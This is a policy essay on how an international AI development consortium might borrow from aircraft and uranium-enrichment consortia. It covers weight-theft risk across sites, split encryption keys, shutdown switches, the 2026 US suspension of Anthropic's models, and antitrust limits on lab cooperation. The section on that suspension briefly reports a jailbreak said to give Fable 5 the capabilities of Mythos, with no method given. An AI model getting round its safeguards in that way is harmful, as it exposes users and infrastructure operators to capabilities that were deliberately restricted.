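To bring the combined risk of ten sites down to the risk of one, the agency would have to cut the yearly chance at each site to about 0.2%. The 2% is an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one, but any small figure would give roughly the same proportional increase in risk as sites are added.

Real sites would not be independent. If they all ran the same faulty software, one attack might succeed everywhere, and ten sites would be hardly more dangerous than one. Their security would also vary. If three sites each have a 1% chance of theft and a fourth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one theft is 12.7%, even assuming independence, and most of that risk comes from the fourth site. If politics prevents an agency from refusing a member's data centre, it will end up with a site like the fourth.

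Aircraft makers can tolerate having many sites because each site has only part of the product. A thief at the Spanish factory gets the drawings for a wing. To get the whole Typhoon, he would also have to break into the other partners, the engine makers and many of the 400 suppliers. By contrast, every site that helps train a model with a method like DiLoCo has a complete copy of the model.

### Splitting the weights and sharing the switch

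MacAskill's plan to split the encrypted weights among the nine founding members would give the model some of the aircraft's protection. His note for Forethought proposes the split "if technically feasible", and nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founders, or six, agreed. He mainly wants to restrain the United States, but the split would also make the weights harder to steal.

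Suppose thieves again have a 2% chance a year of getting each part. Their chance of getting at least six of the nine in the same year is about one in 200 million. But stolen parts accumulate, so after ten years the chance that they have six or more is about one in 530, unless the founders periodically issue new parts that make the old ones useless.

This only protects a model in storage. Chips normally need the decrypted weights to run the model, and during training the weights change at every step. MacAskill wants half of the data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the project runs the model at ten of them, thieves have ten places to look for a decrypted copy, and the chance of a theft goes back to 18.3%. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor, which makes theft harder but still possible.

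The split also changes who can use the model. The United States has 52% of the votes but could not decrypt the model alone, and the other eight founders could decrypt it without the United States. Any four founders could prevent everyone else from using it. If four parts were lost in a war or through carelessness, the project would lose its stored model.

MacAskill's other restraint on the host is the shutdown switches for the data centres. He doesn't settle whether one founding country's leader could use them alone or whether several would have to agree. If one is enough, any of the nine governments could stop the whole project by mistake or to win an argument. If each had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one shutdown that year would be 16.6%. If most of them have to agree, the Dutch prime minister's switch is useless on its own.

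A host that sends soldiers to seize a data centre can also cut the cable to a foreign off switch. The arrangement would be more credible if the chips stopped working unless the founders sent new approval codes every few days, but engineers would have to build that into the hardware before the project began. Even then, no switch could disable a copy of the model that somebody had already taken elsewhere.

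### The theft of F-35 data

Aircraft programmes can lose much more than the drawings for one part, as the F-35 programme did. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2009 that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics through the networks of two or three contractors. In 2016 hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data, including some on the F-35, from an Australian engineering firm with around 50 employees and one IT worker.

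Investigators linked the larger theft to China, which has since developed a stealth fighter, the J-35, that looks a lot like the F-35. An early prototype flew in 2012 with Russian engines. The air force version appeared in public in November 2024, fifteen years after the Journal's report. Nobody outside China can say how much the stolen data helped. Even if it helped a great deal, China needed one of the world's largest aircraft industries to use it, and a poorer buyer of the same files would have got very little from them.

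Stolen data on the F-35 can do damage even if the thief can't build the aircraft. An air force that knows how the jet's radar and electronics work can improve its defences against them, although the data alone doesn't give it an F-35.

### Khan and the centrifuges

Uranium enrichment is a closer match for AI, because a multinational consortium handled a product that many states wanted and its owners needed to contain. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors use, and the same machine can produce material for bombs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges jointly, and their company, Urenco, later ran a plant in each country.

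Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, records that within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, without clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked him to translate the more advanced German designs, and he had them to himself for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers of parts and materials.

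The list of suppliers may have been as valuable as the blueprints. Pakistan could not make many of the parts, so it bought them in Europe, often from firms Khan knew. It first enriched uranium in April 1978, 28 months after Khan left, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that, according to diplomats, inspectors saw equipment in Libya clearly based on the Dutch and German designs.

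Even a very successful centrifuge thief needed years and a great many purchases, which gave governments plenty of opportunities to interrupt him. One order from Libya, for 10,000 centrifuges, would have required about a million parts. Governments would have almost no such opportunities after a theft of model weights, because the only comparable purchase is chips, which the thief may already own or be able to rent.

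But they did not use the opportunities well. Pakistan began looking for inverters, which control the motors of the centrifuges, in August 1975. Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons that British export controls on suitable inverters took effect in November 1978 (Hansard, 1979). By then Pakistan had been enriching uranium for seven months.

### What the Treaty of Almelo controlled

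The treaty's security rules were not obviously bad. A preliminary agreement of the same year, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1970), required each country to protect shared secrets as strictly as its own, never below an agreed minimum, and to name one agency responsible for doing so. A joint committee of the three governments met about four times a year to supervise the collaboration. Citizens of other countries could see confidential information only with the committee's express agreement, and a member had to report any apparent breach.

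Lamont explained that nobody had asked the committee to clear Khan under these rules or told it when he left for Pakistan. The Dutch did not report the breach until long afterwards. The British government asked for a full account in April 1979 because of press allegations, and Lamont said he had received no satisfactory explanation for the delay. According to Laufer, Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan since soon after he joined FDO.

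The treaty set a common standard but left each country to enforce it on its own firms, so the committee depended on the government that had the most to be embarrassed about. The Dutch government was not especially frank with its own parliament either. Argos (2004), a Dutch radio programme, quotes a secret official report of July 1979 concluding that Khan could have gathered all of FDO's centrifuge knowledge, possibly including drawings of the 4M, then the most modern design. The version parliament received did not mention the 4M, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a site on the history of Dutch nuclear energy.

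After the affair, the joint committee decided that the rules were adequate in principle but that the members needed to apply them properly. It asked for regular reports from each country's security authorities. This was an improvement, but the governments were still reporting on their own work. The alternative would have been inspectors who answered to the committee and could enter a subcontractor's office.

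Urenco itself suffered little. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) puts its share of the world enrichment market at nearly 30% by the end of 2012. The people harmed were mostly in other countries and had no contract with Urenco. A lab whose weights leaked would probably lose some business to the thief, but it wouldn't pay for the damage done with the weights either, so an agency can't rely on the partners' self-interest to keep security high enough.

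Passing responsibility down a chain of contractors, as an aircraft consortium does, would also cause trouble here. NETMA doesn't need to know much about the company that casts the Typhoon's engine parts, but the Almelo committee did need to know about FDO. An AI project would have to vet people several contracts down, including data suppliers, chip repairers and translators, if their work brought them near the weights or the training methods.

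### Export consent and the suspension of Fable 5

Each Eurofighter government can block a sale, a power known as export consent. This power also gives it some control after delivery, because the customer needs spares and maintenance. When Germany stopped most arms exports to Saudi Arabia in late 2018, it also held up parts for Typhoons that the Saudis already owned. But the aircraft kept flying, because a shortage of spares takes months or years to ground a fleet.

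A government can cut off access to a hosted model in an afternoon. In June 2026, Anthropic's most advanced models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic limited it to selected organisations. Fable was a public version with extra safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the government's letter as 5:21 pm. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone.

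The reason was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found a method said to give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disagreed. It had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also thought that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

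Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic give Mythos to some trusted American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* describes the order as the first use of an export-control directive against an AI company.

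Allies got no special treatment. According to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*, organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in health care, power and water, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. These organisations lost access along with everyone else. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that Britain lobbied for an exemption and that Washington gave it "zero chance". But a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Politico that the government had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), a Russian news summary. At the G7 summit that week, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

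Europeans drew different lessons. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match Mythos or Fable. He would instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade.

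The events of June support Kutyniok on one point. Anthropic's contracts with its foreign customers gave them no protection against an order from the company's own government. A contract between governments might do better, because breaking it would have diplomatic consequences. An international project would also need an exemption from nationality rules like this one, or its foreign researchers could lose access to the model they were building.

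The safest guarantee for an ally would be a copy of the weights in its own territory, but every copy gives thieves another target. If all nine of MacAskill's founders insisted on a copy they could run, the yearly chance of a theft would rise from 2% to 16.6% under the earlier assumptions. Partners in a fighter program don't face this choice, because a country can keep its own squadrons without holding the means to produce more of them. Splitting the weights wouldn't guarantee access either, since an ally with one part out of nine can't run the model if the others refuse.

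### Open models a few months behind

A fighter's secrets can stay valuable for decades, but all this security may protect AI capabilities that will soon be public anyway. Several companies, most of the leading ones now Chinese, publish the weights of their models. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on its index of general ability. If that still holds, a thief who steals a model on the day of its release gains about three months, and one who steals it ten weeks later gains almost nothing.

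This is a serious argument against spending years on an elaborate treaty to guard a single model. But an average score on general tests may be a poor measure of the abilities that governments most want to contain. An open model can match a closed one at mathematics and school examinations and still be much worse at hacking into a power station.

The gap could also widen. It may be so small partly because methods leak and developers train open models on the answers of closed ones, and a well-guarded project would reduce both. MacAskill's project would also use three to ten times as much computation as anyone else. The companies that publish weights might stop, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns in The Decoder's article against counting on commercial companies to keep releasing them.

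A short lead can be very valuable. Selected organisations got Mythos first so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable during very rapid progress. Theft would take that option away, because the members could no longer slow down without letting the thief catch up or pass them.

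A short lead also makes a model easier to protect, because it needs guarding for less time. If it needs protection for only six months, the chance of a theft from any of ten sites falls from 18.3% to 9.6%. An agency could therefore keep its newest model at one or two very secure sites and give members their own copies once open models had nearly caught up. Allies would always run a slightly older model than the host, and would have to decide whether that was better than depending on access that Washington could withdraw.

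## Partner firms that compete elsewhere

Aircraft makers that work together on one project usually compete on others. Of the Eurofighter partners, BAE and Leonardo are developing a successor to the Typhoon with Japanese industry, while Airbus is promoting a different one. So rivalry between AI labs doesn't by itself rule out a consortium. AI labs differ from aircraft makers in how much helping a partner hurts a firm's other business. A European fighter project collapsed in June 2026 partly over this problem, although its two main companies competed with each other much less often than AI labs do.

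### The collapse of the FCAS fighter

French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in July 2017. They wanted a new fighter that would fly with drones, share data over a common network and replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter from about 2040. In *Germany, France scrap joint fighter jet program*, Tamsut (2026) puts the cost of the whole system at more than €100 billion. France led work on the fighter, with Rafale maker Dassault Aviation as lead contractor. Airbus was the main German partner.

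The two governments agreed to divide the work equally under French leadership. *From Fighter to Cloud* (Tran, 2026) reports that Jean-Pierre Maulny of IRIS, a French think tank, believes they never considered whether this could work. Maulny thinks Dassault should have had more of the fighter because it knew more about building one. Instead, its share fell when Spain joined in 2019 and the partners moved to equal thirds. Airbus represented both Germany and Spain on the fighter, so Dassault was leading a project in which its main competitor had two thirds of the work.

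Dassault also couldn't decide much alone. Archambault (2026), in *The Restructuring of FCAS*, explains that Dassault and the German and Spanish branches of Airbus all had to agree, which paralysed them. He dismisses Dassault's complaint about being outnumbered, since under unanimity any one partner can block a decision. That seems right, but it supports Dassault's broader complaint, because a leader that needs everyone's consent is weak however the partners divide the work.

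The companies also disagreed about access to each other's existing intellectual property. According to RUSI's *FCAS*, politicians had to settle both that and the workshare before the companies could begin developing the technology in 2022. Archambault thinks this compromise at best postponed the break. Dassault and Airbus never submitted bids for the next phase, which was due in 2025 and would have produced aircraft for test flights.

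Accounts of what Dassault wanted differ. Archambault mentions reports that it demanded 80% of the work, which the company denied, and Tran says it asked for 51% of the next phase. In March 2026 its chief executive, Éric Trappier, told reporters that the fighter needed "a real leader", who would judge the subcontractors, settle the aircraft's shape and take responsibility for getting it to fly. Defense News reported that he accepted that a less experienced partner would want to learn, but not that it should co-lead from the start. Airbus was willing to accept Dassault as prime contractor, but wanted a share of the technology and management as well as of the work. The two firms had also not agreed on who would run the test flights.

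Officials in Berlin and Paris confirmed on 8 June 2026 that the joint fighter project was over, though both governments had wanted to save it. In *Failed joint jet project spotlights Europe's defense dilemma*, Noll (2026) reports that Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, blamed the companies and said that "our hands were tied". A French diplomat told TWZ that the German authorities had not thought it possible to put more pressure on industry (*Franco-German Future Fighter Effort Collapses Over Irreconcilable Differences*). The two countries still hope to build the data network together.

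### Did France and Germany want different aircraft?

German Chancellor Friedrich Merz gave a different explanation in February, saying the real difficulty was that the countries needed the aircraft to do different things. France wants it to carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needs neither. A carrier aircraft has to be light enough for the ship's equipment and strong enough to survive very hard landings, so the requirement affects the whole design. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) treats this as part of the problem, and Trappier himself told a French parliamentary commission in September 2025 that nobody had agreed on the aircraft's size. If Merz is right, better relations between the companies would not have saved the project.

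There are some reasons to doubt that this was the whole story. The French requirements were known in 2017, and the three countries' defence chiefs later signed a common statement of their needs, according to an article that Tran cites from around the 2019 Paris air show. The partners could also have built more than one version, as Lockheed Martin did with the F-35, which has a separate carrier model (though the versions ended up sharing far fewer parts than planned). The companies could have fought over subcontractors and test flights even if both air forces had wanted the same aircraft.

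The history of the Eurofighter doesn't settle the matter. France left that project over design responsibility and workshare, but it wanted a carrier aircraft then too. The Eurodrone, a surveillance drone that Airbus is developing with Dassault as a partner, is slightly better evidence because it has no nuclear or carrier role. *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Trappier accused Airbus in July 2026 of trying to exclude Dassault from the drone project. But that was a month after the fighter project collapsed, so the quarrel may have spread from there.

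The FCAS engine is the most useful comparison. France's Safran and Germany's MTU Aero Engines formed a joint company with equal ownership. MTU took the front of the engine and Safran the rear, and they agreed early on who would handle the design, the test engine and the maintenance. This worked fairly well, even though the same governments could not agree on the aircraft. There was some friction when Spain's ITP Aero joined as a partner without a stake in the company.

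A joint company like the engine makers' might not have saved the fighter. Maulny suggests that one might have given Dassault and Airbus the same interests, but he thinks Dassault would have refused to form it. The engine makers were already used to joint companies, so theirs may have been more a result of their willingness to cooperate than a cause of it. Early work on the engine also needed only general information about the aircraft, so the dispute over requirements didn't affect it for a while.

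Archambault mostly blames governments for failing to settle what they wanted, but he also reports that Trappier saw little reason to share the benefits of the fighter, especially export sales. Both explanations are probably right. The governments' different requirements made a compromise harder, and Dassault could do without one because it was still selling the Rafale. In March it expected to negotiate a sale of 114 Rafales to India that year, and Trappier claimed that Dassault could develop the next fighter alone for well below €50 billion. A leading AI lab would find it even easier to leave, because its revenue barely depends on governments.

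### When a firm shares what it knows

Suppose a firm knows a method that would improve the joint product. If it explains the method to its partners, it gains from having a better joint product, but the partners can also use the method against it elsewhere. A firm that looks only at its own profit will share the method if

gain from the better joint product > loss outside the project.

Suppose a firm would gain 10 through the project by sharing a method with its partners. If the partners rarely compete with it elsewhere, sharing might lose it 2 outside the project. The firm would still be 8 better off, so it shares the method. If the partners sell similar products to the same customers, the loss might be 30. Sharing would then leave the firm 20 worse off, so it withholds the method.

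Keeping quiet can hurt the project. If four partners would each gain 10 from the better product, the method is worth 40 to them together, more than the 30 its owner would lose by sharing it. The other three could offer the owner 25 between them, which would leave the owner 5 better off and the three of them 5 better off in total. But they would have to agree on a price before they knew what the method was, and once the owner had explained it well enough for them to judge, they would no longer need to pay. An outside agency would have even more trouble, because it might never learn that the method existed.

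Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The Dynamics of Learning Alliances*, divide the benefits of cooperation into common and private ones, which helps to explain these numbers. Common benefits come from applying what the partners learn to the joint business, and every partner gets some. A firm gets private benefits when it picks up a partner's skills and uses them in its own business outside the alliance. If private benefits are large compared with common ones, the partners race to learn from each other, and a firm that has learned what it wanted may stop contributing or leave.

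When partners also compete, what one firm gains privately from a joint project often hurts the other's business outside it. German industry hoped to become better at designing fighters by working with Dassault, which might then have faced a stronger Airbus in the next export competition. The labs would have the same problem with nearly everything they know. A better way of filtering data or training a model to use tools would improve the joint model, but a partner could also use it in its own commercial model within weeks.

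Governments can give the labs more reason to share their methods by letting them sell the joint model. Part of the private benefit of a method then becomes common, because the partners use it in a product they all sell. If a licence to sell the model raised the owner's gain from sharing a method from 10 to 35, the owner would share it despite a loss of 30. However, the labs would then be selling much the same model and would have to compete on price, service and the software around it. A lab that has the best model today might not want to give up that advantage in exchange for the licence.

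### Knowledge rights and separate teams

Research contracts usually distinguish background knowledge, which a firm brings into a project, from foreground knowledge, which the project produces. They also grant access rights, which are permissions to use some of that knowledge for a stated purpose. Under the European Union's standard research grant agreement, for example, each partner owns the results it produces. The partners identify the background they will need, and each can limit access to its own before joining. A partner can normally use another's background for free in its own part of the work, but may have to pay a fair fee to use it commercially afterwards.

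For an AI project, the background would include each lab's training methods, prepared data, internal software and records of failed experiments. The foreground would include the joint model's weights and any new methods the teams discovered. Lawyers could write rules for all of this fairly easily, but enforcing them would be much harder. Engineers can take apart a competitor's engine to look for a copied part, but they can rarely tell from a finished model's weights how its makers chose the data or the training settings. A lab may also save months just by hearing that a partner tried an idea and gave it up, and a contract can't make its researchers forget what they heard.

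A lab can keep some of its background hidden while the project uses it. For example, it could filter a data set on its own computers and hand over only the result. But whoever runs the main training has to know the model's structure and settings, so the most valuable methods are among the hardest to hide.

The labs could therefore give the project its own staff. Each lab would assign people who worked in a separate building, used separate computers and did not discuss their work with colleagues on commercial models. If this cut the chance of a partner using the method elsewhere from certainty to 20%, the owner's expected loss would fall from 30 to 6. That is less than the gain of 10, so the owner would share the method, as it would at any chance below one in three.

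Staff who change employers make this separation less reliable. If each person who knows the method has a 15% chance of taking it to a competitor, the chance that at least one does is 28% for two people and 39% for three. The expected loss rises from 8.3 to 11.6, so the method becomes too risky to share once a third person needs to know it. These figures assume that people leave independently, although a whole team may follow a popular manager, but a training project would need to tell far more than three people.

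People move between labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). California, where both companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The law still protects trade secrets, but an employer has trouble proving that a former researcher used one rather than general experience.

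Frequent moves also have the opposite effect, because they lower the value of a secret. If a method would reach competitors in six months anyway, its owner loses only six months of advantage by sharing it now. Labs with a shifting workforce may therefore find it easier to cooperate than companies whose engineers stay for thirty years. This helps least with the newest methods, which the project would most want.

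Staff who return to their old jobs as soon as the project ends will take the other partners' methods with them. The agency could pay them to wait a year, as some investment firms do with departing traders, and by then many of the methods would be out of date. But researchers might refuse to join on those terms, because their own skills would go out of date too.

### Banning frontier training outside the project

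MacAskill's ban on frontier training outside the project is more drastic. Besides keeping the project ahead, it would make rivals more willing to share. A partner that learned a valuable method could still use it in smaller models, but not in a frontier model of its own. If that cut the method owner's loss to a fifth of its earlier size, from 30 to 6, the owner would share.

A temporary ban might be enough. Suppose a method loses half its value each year because researchers find better ones. If a partner has to wait one year before using it, the owner loses 15, which is still too much. If the wait is two years, the loss falls to 7.5 and the owner gains by sharing. But a lab that discovered something six months before the ban expired would have good reason to save it for its own next model, so the project's last year could be much less productive than its first.

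The ban would also make the firms less independent. The labs would keep their names, customers and existing models, but each would depend on the project for its next frontier model. Their best researchers would have to join the project, move to smaller models or find other work. After a few years, a lab might no longer have a team able to train a frontier model alone. Aircraft designers face a similar risk between projects. Dassault stopped recruiting for its design office while the future of FCAS and its other programmes was uncertain, according to a union newsletter that Tran cites.

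At that point the arrangement would look more like a public laboratory staffed under contract by the companies than a consortium of independent companies. That might be a reasonable tradeoff for safety, but the governments would lose much of the reason for contracting the labs instead of absorbing them. They would also find it harder to compare prices or change suppliers, because no company outside the project could show that it did the work better.

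### Chip makers that shared suppliers

Rivals have cooperated successfully without giving up their independence. In 1987 fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH because Japanese competitors were taking their customers. The US government paid half of its annual budget of about $200 million.

The members first planned to develop manufacturing processes together. But their processes were among their main advantages over each other, and many did not want to bring their best ones to a shared factory. SEMATECH soon turned to the companies that sold manufacturing equipment to all the members. It paid for better machines, tested them and worked out common requirements for suppliers.

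In the earlier example's terms, the members had found work with a small outside loss, because all of them could buy the better machine and each could keep its own way of using it. Three members left in the early 1990s, and some of them objected to how much money was now going to suppliers.

SEMATECH should have raised its members' total research spending if it persuaded them to do research they would otherwise have neglected, and lowered it if it saved them from duplicating each other's research. In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members with other American chip firms and estimated that membership cut research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9%.

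This suggests that SEMATECH mainly reduced duplication, which is good for the members but weakens the case for the subsidy, since companies that save money by sharing could fund the consortium themselves. The estimate is weaker evidence of whether the research got better. Members might also have spent less because each hoped to rely on the others, and the firms that joined differed from those that did not. The American industry recovered in the early 1990s, but economists still disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed.

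For AI labs, the closest equivalents would be more secure chips, software that keeps a large computing cluster running, and better tools for testing models. Governments could pay for these without asking OpenAI to explain its training methods to Anthropic. But SEMATECH's members never jointly built a chip to sell, so their experience is much stronger evidence for a consortium that develops supporting technology than for one that builds the model itself.

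### Competitors with one centrifuge maker

Urenco, the enrichment company whose technology Khan stole, later shared its centrifuges with a direct competitor. The French company Areva needed centrifuges to replace its old enrichment plant, which used many times more electricity, and Urenco already had some of the best in the world. Urenco had moved its centrifuge development and manufacturing into a separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company, and Areva bought half of that firm in 2006. Before the purchase, France had to sign a treaty that brought it under the security rules of the Treaty of Almelo.

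Enrichment Technology Company designs and makes centrifuges for its two owners, which run their own plants and compete to sell enrichment to power companies. Areva, one of the owners, got the machines as "black boxes" that it could use without learning how to make them, so the joint firm held the most sensitive knowledge.

The European Commission worried that the two companies would use their joint firm to coordinate sales. It approved the deal in 2004 only after they gave up vetoes over each other's expansion and agreed to stop commercially sensitive information from passing through the joint firm. They also promised to give more information to the European agency that oversees nuclear supplies, so that it could watch for problems. Limits on the information that passes through a joint firm can prevent collusion and also protect each owner's secrets from the other.

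A joint AI company could follow the same pattern by training a general model and supplying it to several labs, which would build competing products on it. But the cases differ in two important ways. Urenco brought the technology and Areva brought money and a large order, so they did not have to pool two sets of secret methods. Power companies had also never cared which centrifuge enriched their uranium, whereas a lab's customers often choose it for its model. The pattern may therefore suit a company that is behind and wants to buy into a leader's technology more than it suits two leaders of similar strength.

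### What competition law allows

Cooperation between rivals can harm customers who have no say in it. This is a small problem with a fighter, because the governments that buy it asked the makers to work together and can inspect the costs if they suspect they are paying too much. An AI project would affect millions of businesses and individuals who never signed the contract. If the labs stopped competing to build better models, those customers would pay more or wait longer for improvements.

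In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing without asking whether it had some benefit, but they usually weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires them to do this for joint research and production. It also limits the damages partners owe if they notify the government of their venture and later lose a private lawsuit. A customer that proved a loss of $100 million would normally receive triple that, $300 million, but could recover only the $100 million plus interest and legal costs from a notified venture.

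The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that this protection is only partial. It is mainly concerned with agreements to slow AI development, which a court could treat as limits on output or innovation. A joint project to build a model is easier to defend, but its meetings would still give competitors a chance to compare prices and release dates.

| What the labs do together | Main concern for a competition authority |
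|---|---|
| Exchange information about attacks and security flaws | Little, if they leave out prices, customers and plans |
| Set common safety tests | The tests may keep smaller companies out |
| Develop one model | The partners may compete less on research or learn each other's commercial plans |
| Agree to release models more slowly | Customers wait longer for better products |

The European Union automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%, and OpenAI alone had far more than that among consumer chatbots in the figures Tan and colleagues cite. The leading labs would therefore have to justify their specific project. The automatic exemption also requires that every partner have full access to the results. MacAskill's plan does not give the labs that access, because the project would own the model.

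Governments can also authorise cooperation that could expose companies to antitrust claims if they arranged it alone. The US Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against such claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The defence applies only under American law, so an international project would need something similar from each member whose market it affected. A ban on outside training should also come from governments, because it would look much like a cartel if the labs agreed on it privately.

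American officials are sceptical that labs need an exemption merely to work on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. The department already has a procedure for telling companies whether it would object to a plan. A 2014 policy statement also reassures companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks, but it does not clearly cover agreements on the pace of development or release dates.

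### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried to cooperate on something less ambitious than a joint model. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were planning a safety standards body without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, but apparently had not done so by early December.

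They based the plan on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a federal regulator that must approve its rules, and nearly all brokers who deal with the public must belong to it. The labs also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House order failed to get enough support within the administration. Without a law behind it, the new body could set a good standard but would have no way to make a reluctant lab follow it.

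In September, the working group had still not settled many details, including who could join and whether the body would test models itself, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Some members of the group thought the US government centre that already does some of this testing lacked the resources to do enough.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, objects to the leading labs writing the rules. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, calls them "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, and compares their plans with how the United States treated credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the financial regulator recognised three agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage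 securities behind the financial crisis.

The comparison is fair as a warning about closed membership. A standards body can also favour large companies unintentionally. If certification cost $50 million, that would be 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October, but 10% of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million. But according to the Chinese summary, Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. The founders would then bear most of the early costs, which makes the arrangement look less like a cartel.

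The charge fits an agreement on pace better, because an agreement to slow down limits output, as a cartel does, even if every company that signs it sincerely fears the alternative. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. He also wanted the US government to loosen antitrust restrictions so that companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez told a conference that this should raise red flags, Karadeglia and Lord (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the labs' request for an exemption a ruse.

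Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate here. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, accepts that many of the labs' safety views are genuine, but points out that cheaper models threaten their business, which gives them a commercial reason to want strict rules. Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere sells competing models to large organisations.

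Gomez does not oppose common standards. In November Cohere signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" together with OpenAI, Anthropic, seven other companies and six governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards, though nobody has explained how anyone would enforce this. Google did not sign. Gomez had written that the dispute was over who makes the rules, and a declaration that governments also signed is more consistent with that position than a body founded by three of his competitors.

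A joint model would give a company like Cohere a stronger complaint, because public money would be helping its largest competitors work together. The agency could respond by opening some of the work to outside bidders and licensing the results to every company on equal terms. But the more companies get a licence, the more a lab loses by contributing its best methods. A lab that would lose 30 by sharing a method with three partners would be even less willing to share it if the whole industry could license the result.

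## Which parts of the consortium contract still work

Rivalry between labs threatens the joint company more than it threatens any other part of the aircraft contract. Governments could drop it and still use other parts, because most of those don't require the labs to trust each other.

| Mechanism | Condition it needs | What threatens it in AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agency as customer | The states can agree, and the supplier needs their orders | Mass market | Needs changing |
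| Joint company as sole contractor | Partners lose little by sharing what they know | Fiercer rivalry | Fails for leading labs |
| Fixed specification and price | Both sides can describe and test the result beforehand | Open-ended research | Fails for a new model |
| Workshare by order size | States order countable units, and firms can make the parts separately | Easy copying and open-ended research | Fails |
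| Staged orders | The buyer learns something useful before each payment | Open-ended research, because targets go out of date | Carries over |
| Shared ownership of results | Firms can hand over results without helping a competitor | Fiercer rivalry and mass market | Needs changing |
| Export consent | The owners keep some control after delivery | Easy copying | Needs changing |
| Open accounts | Auditors can separate the project's costs from the firm's other costs | Mass market, because the same chips and staff serve it | Needs changing |
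| Resident government inspectors | Inspectors recognise a fault and can hold up payment | Open-ended research and fiercer rivalry | Needs changing |
| Payment on termination | Both sides can tell what the supplier spent and why it stopped | Open-ended research | Needs changing |

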